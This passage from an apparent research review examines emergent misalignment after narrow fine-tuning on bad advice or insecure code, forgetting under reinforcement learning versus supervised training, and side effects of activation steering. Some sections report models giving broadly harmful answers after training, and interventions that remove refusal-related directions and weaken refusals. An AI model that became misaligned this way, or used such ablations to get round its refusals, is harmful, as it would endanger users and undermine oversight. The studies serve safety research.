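At first, the misalignment also seemed very easy to remove. About 40 examples of good financial advice brought the model back to normal, and further training on bad advice no longer misaligned it. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, training on bad advice could misalign the model again. They reproduced the original misalignment, so their results are stronger evidence that the cure is fragile than that the misalignment is.

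### How far does the misalignment spread?

Some of the apparent spread comes from the test questions. One of the eight standard questions asks how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice will answer it badly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it also falls outside the subject of the training data.

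Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as prompts become less like the training data. They collected 822 prompts from real users that a model could answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how much the original model's activations differed in direction from the average for the training prompts. A judge model then scored each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

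Across 12 combinations of model and training data, more distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers (average rank correlation −0.73). Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern can't be explained by distant prompts being harder to answer badly alone. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as broad but uneven in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

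This is encouraging for predicting side effects, because the measurement needs only the original model and the training data. But the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well it works for a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

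Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question did not change its meaning, but the harmfulness scores for different versions of the same question varied by 51 to 74 points on average. The correlation with distance was between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But finding that direction requires training and testing the misaligned model, so it cannot be used as an advance warning.

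Li and colleagues also reject the popular idea that the model adopts an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, harmfulness showed no consistent relation to distance from the training data. However, this contrast with fine-tuning does not hold in all four of their models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the correlation was −0.66 under the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

### A common direction and common attention heads

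Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on different narrow datasets. For each model, they took the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The directions of these differences were similar across datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and removing one model's direction could reduce misalignment in another. A single check or correction might therefore work for different kinds of narrow training.

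Li and colleagues found that how closely the directions agree depends on the training data. In Olmo, the average cosine between the directions from medical and financial advice was 0.77, but the cosine between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, while removing the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so the increase is hard to explain as a simple reversal of the correction. Removing a random direction would show whether losing any part of the activations has a similar effect.

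Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for components as well as a direction common to different misaligned models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports data, using rank-32 adapters. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the residual stream towards the misalignment direction. Three of the five most influential heads were the same in all three models.

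The overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total. If three lists of five were drawn at random from those 96, all three would share a head only about once in 70 attempts. To test whether the selected heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's five heads with those from the original model. They did the same with ten random sets of heads in the same layers for comparison.

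| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five selected heads restored | With five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, and scores on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one question. The three common heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned models. Copying their outputs from one model to another recovered 59% to 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

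These rates come from only nine prompts with 16 answers each, and between 11% and 23% of answers remained misaligned. A head's output also reflects changes in earlier layers, so the test does not show that the adapter's changes to these heads cause the misalignment. The test also does not answer Li and colleagues' objection, because all three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for advice datasets. Repeating the test on a model trained on insecure code would show whether the common heads depend on that similarity.

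## Which measure of size predicts what a fine-tuned model forgets?

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at other things, which is called forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting so far is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task. Measures of how far the weights moved predict it less well, and a count of changed weights depends heavily on rounding. The advantage of KL is large in a small test network but less certain in language models.

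### Reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared supervised training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success, with no penalty for departing from the original model. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. They measured the robot model's forgetting by testing it on opening and closing drawers.

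More aggressive training tends to increase both learning and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left performance on the old ones almost unchanged. Supervised training reached similar accuracy only with a substantial loss of older abilities, especially in mathematics. Supervised training on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

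### Comparing the measures in a toy network

To compare measures over many runs, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. In their task, ParityMNIST, any digit of the right parity is correct, so the network may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for an image of a 4. Many different ways of answering therefore score 100%, just as a mathematics problem has many correct written solutions. The researchers first trained a three-layer network on ParityMNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of images of clothing, then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

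Supervised training used arbitrarily chosen correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure of size. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve accounts for.

| Measure | What it compares | R² |
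|---|---|---|
| KL(original‖changed) | Outputs on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(changed‖original) | Outputs on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | Outputs on the new task | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between probabilities | Outputs on the new task | 0.56 |
| Spectral norm (the most the change can lengthen an input of length 1) | Weights | 0.58 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 (counts weights more if the old task is sensitive to them) | Weights | 0.58 |
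| L1 distance (summed absolute changes) | Weights | 0.34 |
| L2 distance | Activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance | Activations | 0.52 |

The Fisher-weighted measure uses inputs from the old task but accounts for only 58% of the variation in forgetting. Measuring outputs is not enough either, since the L2 distance between probabilities predicts forgetting no better than the best weight measures. This may be because the L2 distance barely increases when the changed model assigns almost no probability to an answer to which the original assigned some, while KL(original‖changed) rises steeply.

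The 96% figure applies only to the toy network. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic curve in KL accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise because the errors average zero, but errors from an ordinary least-squares fit average zero whatever their cause. They give no comparable figures for weight or activation changes in the language models, so the numerical ranking of the measures comes only from the toy network.

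### Training on the closest correct answers

To test whether moving far in KL causes forgetting or only correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels that would keep KL low. For each image, they calculated the distribution that puts all its probability on correct labels but is otherwise as close as possible to the original network's output. This "oracle" distribution keeps the correct labels' probabilities in their original proportions and rescales them to sum to 1.

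Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the original network gives each even label 18% and each odd label 2%. The oracle gives each even label 20%. A network that always answers 0 is just as accurate but much further from the original:

KL(oracle‖original) = ln(0.20/0.18) ≈ 0.11 nats

KL(always 0‖original) = ln(1/0.18) ≈ 1.71 nats

The example uses KL(changed‖original) because the opposite order becomes infinite when the changed model gives a possible label zero probability.

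Supervised training on labels drawn from the oracle caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning and gave the best trade-off. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. So in the toy setting, the answers a network learns to give seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

This suggests why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. It makes the model's own successful outputs more probable, and discarding the failures from its outputs leaves the closest distribution that is always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully successful model, but the proof requires conditions that neural networks generally don't meet. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that used the current model's own answers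 caused less forgetting than the two that used answers from elsewhere, whether or not the method also used wrong answers.

### A weaker relationship in other language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. In Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training on each of three tasks lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 28 to 39 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by at most 3.4 points with their main method and 7.7 points with a simpler one. But KL predicted these drops in accuracy less reliably.

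The next table covers their two smallest models. Each cell gives the drop in average accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by KL(original‖changed) on the new task. The supervised examples were correct answers written by either the original model or a larger Llama model. IFEval tests instruction following, MMLU tests general knowledge, and in Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

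| Model and new task | Supervised, own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9; KL 52.4 | 26.2; KL 61.1 | 1.6; KL 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6; KL 39.3 | 28.9; KL 48.4 | 0.3; KL 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3; KL 796.7 | 24.2; KL 1,254.7 | −0.6; KL 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0; KL 25.0 | 6.2; KL 47.8 | 0.6; KL 1.5 |
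| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0; KL 3.0 | 11.9; KL 9.2 | 0.5; KL 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5; KL 896.1 | 29.5; KL 846.6 | 0.9; KL 34.9 |

The correlation between KL and the drop is 0.52, so a linear fit on KL accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the drop (0.52² ≈ 0.27). Reinforcement learning has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. But of the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger KL has the smaller drop in four of the six rows. The correlation falls to 0.37 without the reinforcement-learning runs.

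Within a single task, the correlation is between 0.75 and 0.90, though each figure comes from only six runs. Pooling the tasks makes the relationship look weaker, because supervised training on Countdown gave KL values of roughly 800 to 1,250, compared with 3 to 48 on MMLU, but the drops were similar. Such large values suggest that Chen and colleagues summed KL over whole answers, in which case KL would partly reflect answer length. KL may therefore be useful for comparing very different training methods on one task, but much less useful for comparing tasks or similar methods.

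The runs on the model's own answers also limit what the oracle experiment can show, because they show that training on data close to the original model's outputs does not guarantee that the trained model stays close. Correct answers sampled from the original model follow the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so training on them should keep KL low. In Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, it instead produced ten times the KL of reinforcement learning and the largest drop in the table. Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice, so the model may have learned accidental details of the sample. A learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less. Sampling new answers from the current model before each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting in two Qwen models.

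### Counting changed weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* suggests a simpler reason for the difference in forgetting, which is that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. It found that in released models, reinforcement learning had changed roughly 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised training had changed 85% to 94%. In two further experiments, training only the weights that had changed produced models that performed at least as well as those from full training.

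These percentages depend on what counts as a change. The study treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share of changed weights in one Mistral model rises from 11% to 41%. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a tolerance proportional to each weight's size. By this measure, reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, and supervised training between 81% and 99%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised training, but "a small subnetwork" does not describe every case well.

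Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights to the 16-bit number format used in training. When they repeated it in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse. They report this check in one sentence without figures, but later work supports the explanation.

### How rounding hides small updates

Developers usually train these models with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. This gives it 128 evenly spaced values from one power of two up to the next. For a weight of 0.015625, the next value up is about 0.015747, so an increase of less than half that gap, about 0.00006, rounds back to the original. Reinforcement learning typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, a twentieth of that amount. An update generally changes the bfloat16 value only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's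 size.

A program that stores weights only in 16 bits loses each of these small updates. Many programs also keep a 32-bit copy, in which small updates can add up until the 16-bit value changes. This helps explain why the share of changed weights grows as training continues.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect at each training step in five models. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same. Supervised training usually takes larger steps, so rounding erases fewer of its updates. In their tests, reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, and at the lower rates it needs, most updates are too small to change the 16-bit values. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) gives the same explanation, reporting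 that nearly all weights had non-zero 32-bit updates while about 99% of the 16-bit values didn't change.

Zhu and colleagues found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, but they argue that rounding cannot fully explain it. They compared five models trained from the same original with different data and methods. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of a pair of models changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the original model's structure steers updates towards particular weights. Rounding could produce some of this overlap, because the models start from the same weights and smaller weights need smaller updates to change.

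*Sparsity Curse* (2026) still describes reinforcement-learning updates as sparse at 16-bit precision. It also reports that the updates to two models trained with reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular within each layer. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two models can change the same weights in unrelated ways.

The number of changed weights is still not a good predictor of side effects. Depending on the number format, the same training can change a minority of the weights or nearly all of them, with no reported difference in performance. Changing a single super weight, however, can destroy a model's abilities.

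### Outputs on which inputs?

KL tracks behaviour more directly, but only on the inputs where someone measures it. Measuring it on the new task is convenient because those inputs are already available, and a language model has too many older abilities to test them all. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they do not know why a larger shift on the new task would disrupt older abilities.

The toy network shows that KL and forgetting need not go together. Along with each image, it receives a number that is 1 for digits and −1 for clothing. A fine-tuned network could use that number to change all its answers about digits and none about clothing, giving a large KL and no forgetting, or to ruin only its answers about clothing, giving a KL of zero and severe forgetting. The close fit in the experiments means ordinary training rarely produced such networks, but a deliberate edit might produce one.

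Both studies tested KL on models trained for a whole task, where the new inputs are varied and the updates spread widely. A fact edit has a much narrower target, and checking only a few outputs can miss severe damage elsewhere. For example, one ROME edit ruined GPT-2 XL, but the locality score did not reveal the damage.

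## Do small activation changes leave other behaviour unchanged?

Steering that is weak enough to keep a model's text fluent still changes many behaviours besides its target. In tests on three models, steering one behaviour shifted between 22 and 33 others on average, out of 66. Most of these side effects were small, and they can be partly predicted from measurements on the unsteered model. General abilities often survive weak steering, but a model that passes tests of some abilities may still be worse at others.

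### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 assistant behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, adding jokes, writing security checks into code and refusing borderline requests. They built a steering vector for each behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B by averaging the difference in activations over about 50 pairs of prompts. They added each vector at every token in one middle layer. A vector counted as working only if it moved its own behaviour in the intended direction, which 52 vectors did in each Gemma model and 47 did in Qwen.

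For each working vector, they found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, in which no sampled output degenerated. An output counted as degenerate if it was too repetitive or if its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by more than 20%. The collapse that occurs at high strength therefore has little effect on the results.

Each model then wrote four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths within this range. The prompts included coding problems, messages from upset customers and borderline harmful requests. This came to about 128,000 answers per model. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4.

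Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength for each pair of steered and measured behaviours. They averaged the slopes over prompts to form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying a slope by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in score. For example, a slope of 5 over a range from −0.02 to 0.02 gives a change of 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points.

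| Model | Greatest strength, as a share of the residual stream's length | Pairs with a side effect | Side effects per steered behaviour | Median size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8% to 6%, depending on the vector | 33% | 22 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2% to 10% | 49% | 32 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% to 80% | 50% | 33 | 0.25 |

The table includes only side effects that passed a statistical test corrected for the thousands of pairs. The study could reliably detect changes of about 0.1 points or more. In Gemma 3 4B, 7% of the side effects exceeded half a point, compared with more than 20% in the other two models. The largest side effect in Gemma came from steering it towards clearer explanations of policy, which increased its unrequested suggestions by 1.09 points.

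A vector's length relative to the stream is a poor predictor of its side effects across models. The vectors in Qwen were several times longer by this measure than those in Gemma 3 12B, but had about as many side effects. In Gemma 3 4B, even vectors no longer than 6% of the stream's length had 22 side effects each. Liu found that a single dimension accounts for nearly all the length of that model's stream, which may be why such short vectors have so much effect.

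Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the learned directions rather than from disturbing the model in general. However, the comparison covered six entries of the matrix and one random seed.

The matrix is fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt it from two separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86. Estimates for a single kind of prompt, such as coding problems, are much less reliable. In Gemma 3 4B, after they subtracted each pair's average effect, the differences between kinds of prompt correlated at only 0.28 between halves. A small average effect can also hide effects that reverse from one input to another.

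All the scores depend on an automated judge. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, their ratings met the study's standard for agreement with the judge on only four.

### More elaborate or more terse

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Behaviours such as volunteering suggestions, giving examples and explaining in steps are at one end, and minimal answers and punchy wording are at the other. So steering many different behaviours has much the same effect, making answers more elaborate or more terse.

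Ong and colleagues found that a model based on answer length explained only 11% to 19% of the variation, so this pattern probably didn't arise mainly because the judge gave longer answers higher scores on everything. In unsteered answers, the strongest common pattern among the 67 scores explained no more than 10% of the variation, so the judge does not normally score the behaviours as if they were one.

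Checking a new vector for a shift towards elaborate or terse answers would catch many side effects, but far from all. About half of the individual side effects came more from other patterns, and at least 80% kept the same sign after Ong and colleagues removed this main pattern. The main pattern accounted for most of the effect on four core safety behaviours in Qwen but less than half in the two Gemma models, so the check would reveal more about safety in Qwen.

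### Similar vectors, different side effects

Cosine similarity between steering vectors is a weak guide to whether they will affect each other's behaviours, although people who use them often assume that a low similarity rules this out. In the 67-behaviour study, it explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fitting, and less than 1% in Gemma 3 12B. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. No single version was best in every model, so choosing one would require measuring the side effects it was supposed to predict.

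The side effect of steering can change sign depending on which of two behaviours is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so any forecast based on it must be wrong about one of the two effects in each of these pairs.

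Asymmetry accounts for only part of cosine similarity's error. The same study's figures imply that even the best possible symmetric measure would fail to capture somewhat more than a third of the matrix, measured by its squared entries, while cosine similarity fails to capture more than three quarters.

Measuring the cosine similarity between a new vector and the refusal direction is no better as a safety check, because a vector perpendicular to that direction may still weaken refusal. The correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models, but not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of them.

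Raj also found that a steering vector's direction does little to predict the size of its side effects. In four models, Raj steered each of seven behaviours at seven depths, adding vectors 20% as long as the residual stream, and measured the effect on the other six. Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect, but its absolute value had almost no correlation (0.04) with the size of the effect.

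The depth of the intervention mattered more. The average side effect was about 3.6 percentage points 42% of the way through the models, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other six depths. In three of the four models, most of the behaviours were also easiest to steer at the 42% depth. Choosing a layer only for its effect on the target behaviour may therefore increase the effect on other behaviours.

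### Removing two dimensions

Steering can also remove part of an activation. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied side effects by removing a plane from the residual stream. Their main tests used five kinds of request that a model might refuse (harmful, copyrighted, sexually explicit, deceptive and against platform policy) and treated each kind as a separate behaviour.

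They presented each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and recorded the difference in activations. The plane for each kind of request consists of the two directions along which these differences vary most. At full strength, the intervention replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − b₁(b₁·h) − b₂(b₂·h)

where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane. The outcome was the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY".

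| Model | Change for the same kind of request | Average change for the other four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.11 | 2.99 |

The side effects were 91% to 96% as large as the intended effects. A change of 3.71 multiplies or divides the odds of refusing rather than complying by about 41. The intervention removes only two dimensions out of thousands, but it was hardly selective.

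These five behaviours are a hard test of selectivity because each ends in the same choice between refusing and complying. The results are therefore less informative about unrelated behaviours than the wider study is, although Sharma and colleagues saw broadly similar patterns with sycophancy.

Removing random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than removing the learned ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the learned directions, because a random plane in a space of 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 1/2,048 of an activation's squared length. If the learned planes contained more, removing them changed the activation more. Raj's controls are more informative because they match the size of the disturbance.

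Sharma and colleagues also tested whether overlap between planes predicts side effects. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine of the angles between two planes, which is 1 if the planes are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They first removed the two directions most closely related to the choice between refusing and complying, because these would otherwise make all the planes look alike.

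Overlap between the planes helped identify which behaviours could affect each other, but not how strongly. Effects tended to be large when the planes overlapped and the removed plane also lay close to the directions related to refusal. This did not hold equally in every model. The correlation between overlap and effect size was 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, while a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a different pattern.

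### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues propose uses different vectors for steering a behaviour and for recognising it. It needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model and has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activations four or five layers after the steering layer. The probe's weights form a vector r.
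2. Fit a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer.
3. To forecast how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j, compute r_j · (Wv_i), where v_i is the steering vector for i.

W estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe measures how much the result resembles behaviour j. A positive value predicts an increase in j, and a negative value predicts a decrease.

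This allows asymmetric forecasts. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probes are (1, −1) and (1, 1). Steering A should then change B by (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, while steering B should change A by (0, 1)·(1, −1) = −1. The cosine between the steering vectors is 0, so a similarity check would predict no effect either way.

Ong and colleagues tested the method by comparing the forecast for each steered behaviour with its measured side effects. The table gives average rank correlations.

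| Forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine, adjusted for directions common to all activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Steer the model, then apply the probe | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Best possible, given noise in the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

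The full method beats cosine similarity in every model but remains far below the best possible score. Using the real change in activations, measured by steering the model, clearly helped only in Gemma 3 12B, so most of the error comes from the probes and not from W. The probes are trained on ordinary text, and steered activations may not resemble the activations that such text produces. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised reliably. With all 67, the full method's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

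Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50% to 58%. Cosine similarity did nearly as well as the method, with 66%, 75% and 67%, and a matched comparison found no statistically clear difference in any model. The method's advantage is therefore better established for ranking side effects than for predicting their signs. The method also works for behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

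The forecast missed most of the largest side effects. The tenth it flagged as largest included only 18% to 23% of the tenth that were actually largest, although it predicted the right sign for at least 90% of those it did include. Some behaviours are more sensitive than others, whatever vector is added. Ranking behaviours by their average response to other vectors found large side effects more often, but this requires measurements from many steered runs. Someone with those measurements could use them to decide which behaviours to check, and use the forecast to estimate which way each will move.

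### Steering within a loss budget

Steering can also damage a model's general abilities. Raj measured how strongly Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B can be steered before this happens. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, up and down in each model, for a total of 56 cases.

Raj first chose the layer that gave the best control of the behaviour, then tested strengths on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science and HellaSwag for everyday reasoning. A strength α was acceptable if, on all three,

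L(α) ≥ −ε

where L(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and ε is the budget. A measured loss of 1 point with an interval from −2.5 to 0.5 would fail a 1-point budget but pass a 3-point one. Raj took the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no steering was both useful and acceptable, and froze this choice before testing on new questions.

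| Budget, in percentage points | Cases with a nonzero strength, out of 56 | Cases that kept both the gain and the budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour carried over well from the selection data to new data. Across the 109 different nonzero settings, the rank correlation between gains on the two sets was 0.945. The average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the selection data and 12.4 on the new data. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their gain, but only nine stayed within the budget.

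The low success rate at 1 point may reflect sampling noise rather than more harm from steering than expected. Suppose steering turns 2% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy does not change, but the lower end of the interval is about one point below zero, which puts the setting at the edge of failure. Choosing settings because they passed once also favours those that were lucky in the first sample. Noise affects the results at 3 and 5 points less, but about a quarter of those settings still failed.

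Raj used three controls to test whether the vector's direction mattered. He compared each setting with random vectors of the same length, and with vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer was treated as showing the behaviour. The third control used random vectors scaled to cause nearly the same average KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. All three kinds of vector had average effects close to zero on the target behaviour.

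The KL control is the most relevant to side effects. In it, a learned vector changes the target much more than a random vector does when both disturb unrelated predictions by the same amount on average. The two vectors could still cause different losses of ability, because equal KL divergence can reflect quite different changes.

### Abilities outside the budget

The budget limits losses only on the abilities it covers. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on ordinary text and on GSM8K. On average, perplexity rose by 6.6% and GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points, more than three times the budget. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so each answer was worth 1.6 points, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. GSM8K may be more affected than multiple-choice tests because a written solution has many steps at which steering could cause an error, while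 a multiple-choice question needs only one decision.

Free text also revealed problems with the target behaviour itself. A judge model rated answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that changed as intended when steered in either direction. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although the same vectors had reduced the probability of false answers in the two-choice tests. Some of Llama 3.1's answers did not end within 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded the 12 affected sets of answers, so the ratings omit the most obvious failures.

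### Steering compared with a written instruction

Prompts can also change behaviour, so how much the side effects of steering matter depends partly on how they compare with those of prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 steering methods with LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They tried to make the models' answers express a given concept, usually testing each method on 500 concepts. For the stronger kind of prompt, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

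The study used eleven measures of side effects:

- relevance to the user's instruction and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and strict instruction following
- truthfulness and two forms of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

For each of the eleven measures, Yang and colleagues divided the amount the score worsened by the range of the scale, then averaged the results. For example, a fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 2 counts as 0.1. Improvements count as negative.

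In both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the written prompt also had a larger average side effect. The strongest method, A-PSR, learns vectors for every layer and adjusts their strength at each token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model, with an average side effect of 0.11, and by 1.30 points in the 9B model, with an average side effect of 0.12.

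The result does not depend much on giving the eleven measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of several distributions. In 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no other method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects when all sets of weights were equally likely. When the weights concentrated on a few measures, the figures fell to 89% and 92%, so someone who cares about only one or two side effects might reasonably choose steering.

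The next table gives results for the 2B model on 50 concepts, in English and four other languages. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 2. The steering vector is the usual difference of averages.

| Method | Gain in concept expression, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
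| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The ordinary steering vector was the least effective of the four and damaged fluency the most. It increased concept expression as much in the other languages as in English, but the losses of relevance and fluency were more than twice as large. Testing only in English would have shown that the vector worked, but not how much harm it did in the other languages.

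Parts of the comparison's design may have favoured prompting. The single-layer methods all acted at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model and may be too late for some concepts. Each point in the comparison also uses one strength for every concept, although the strength that works varies greatly between concepts. The loss of relevance partly reflects the task, which asks for the concept even when it has nothing to do with the question, but prompting did better on the same task. Steering remains useful for producing stronger effects than a prompt does and for adjusting strength continuously.

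### Does weaker steering mean proportionally smaller side effects?

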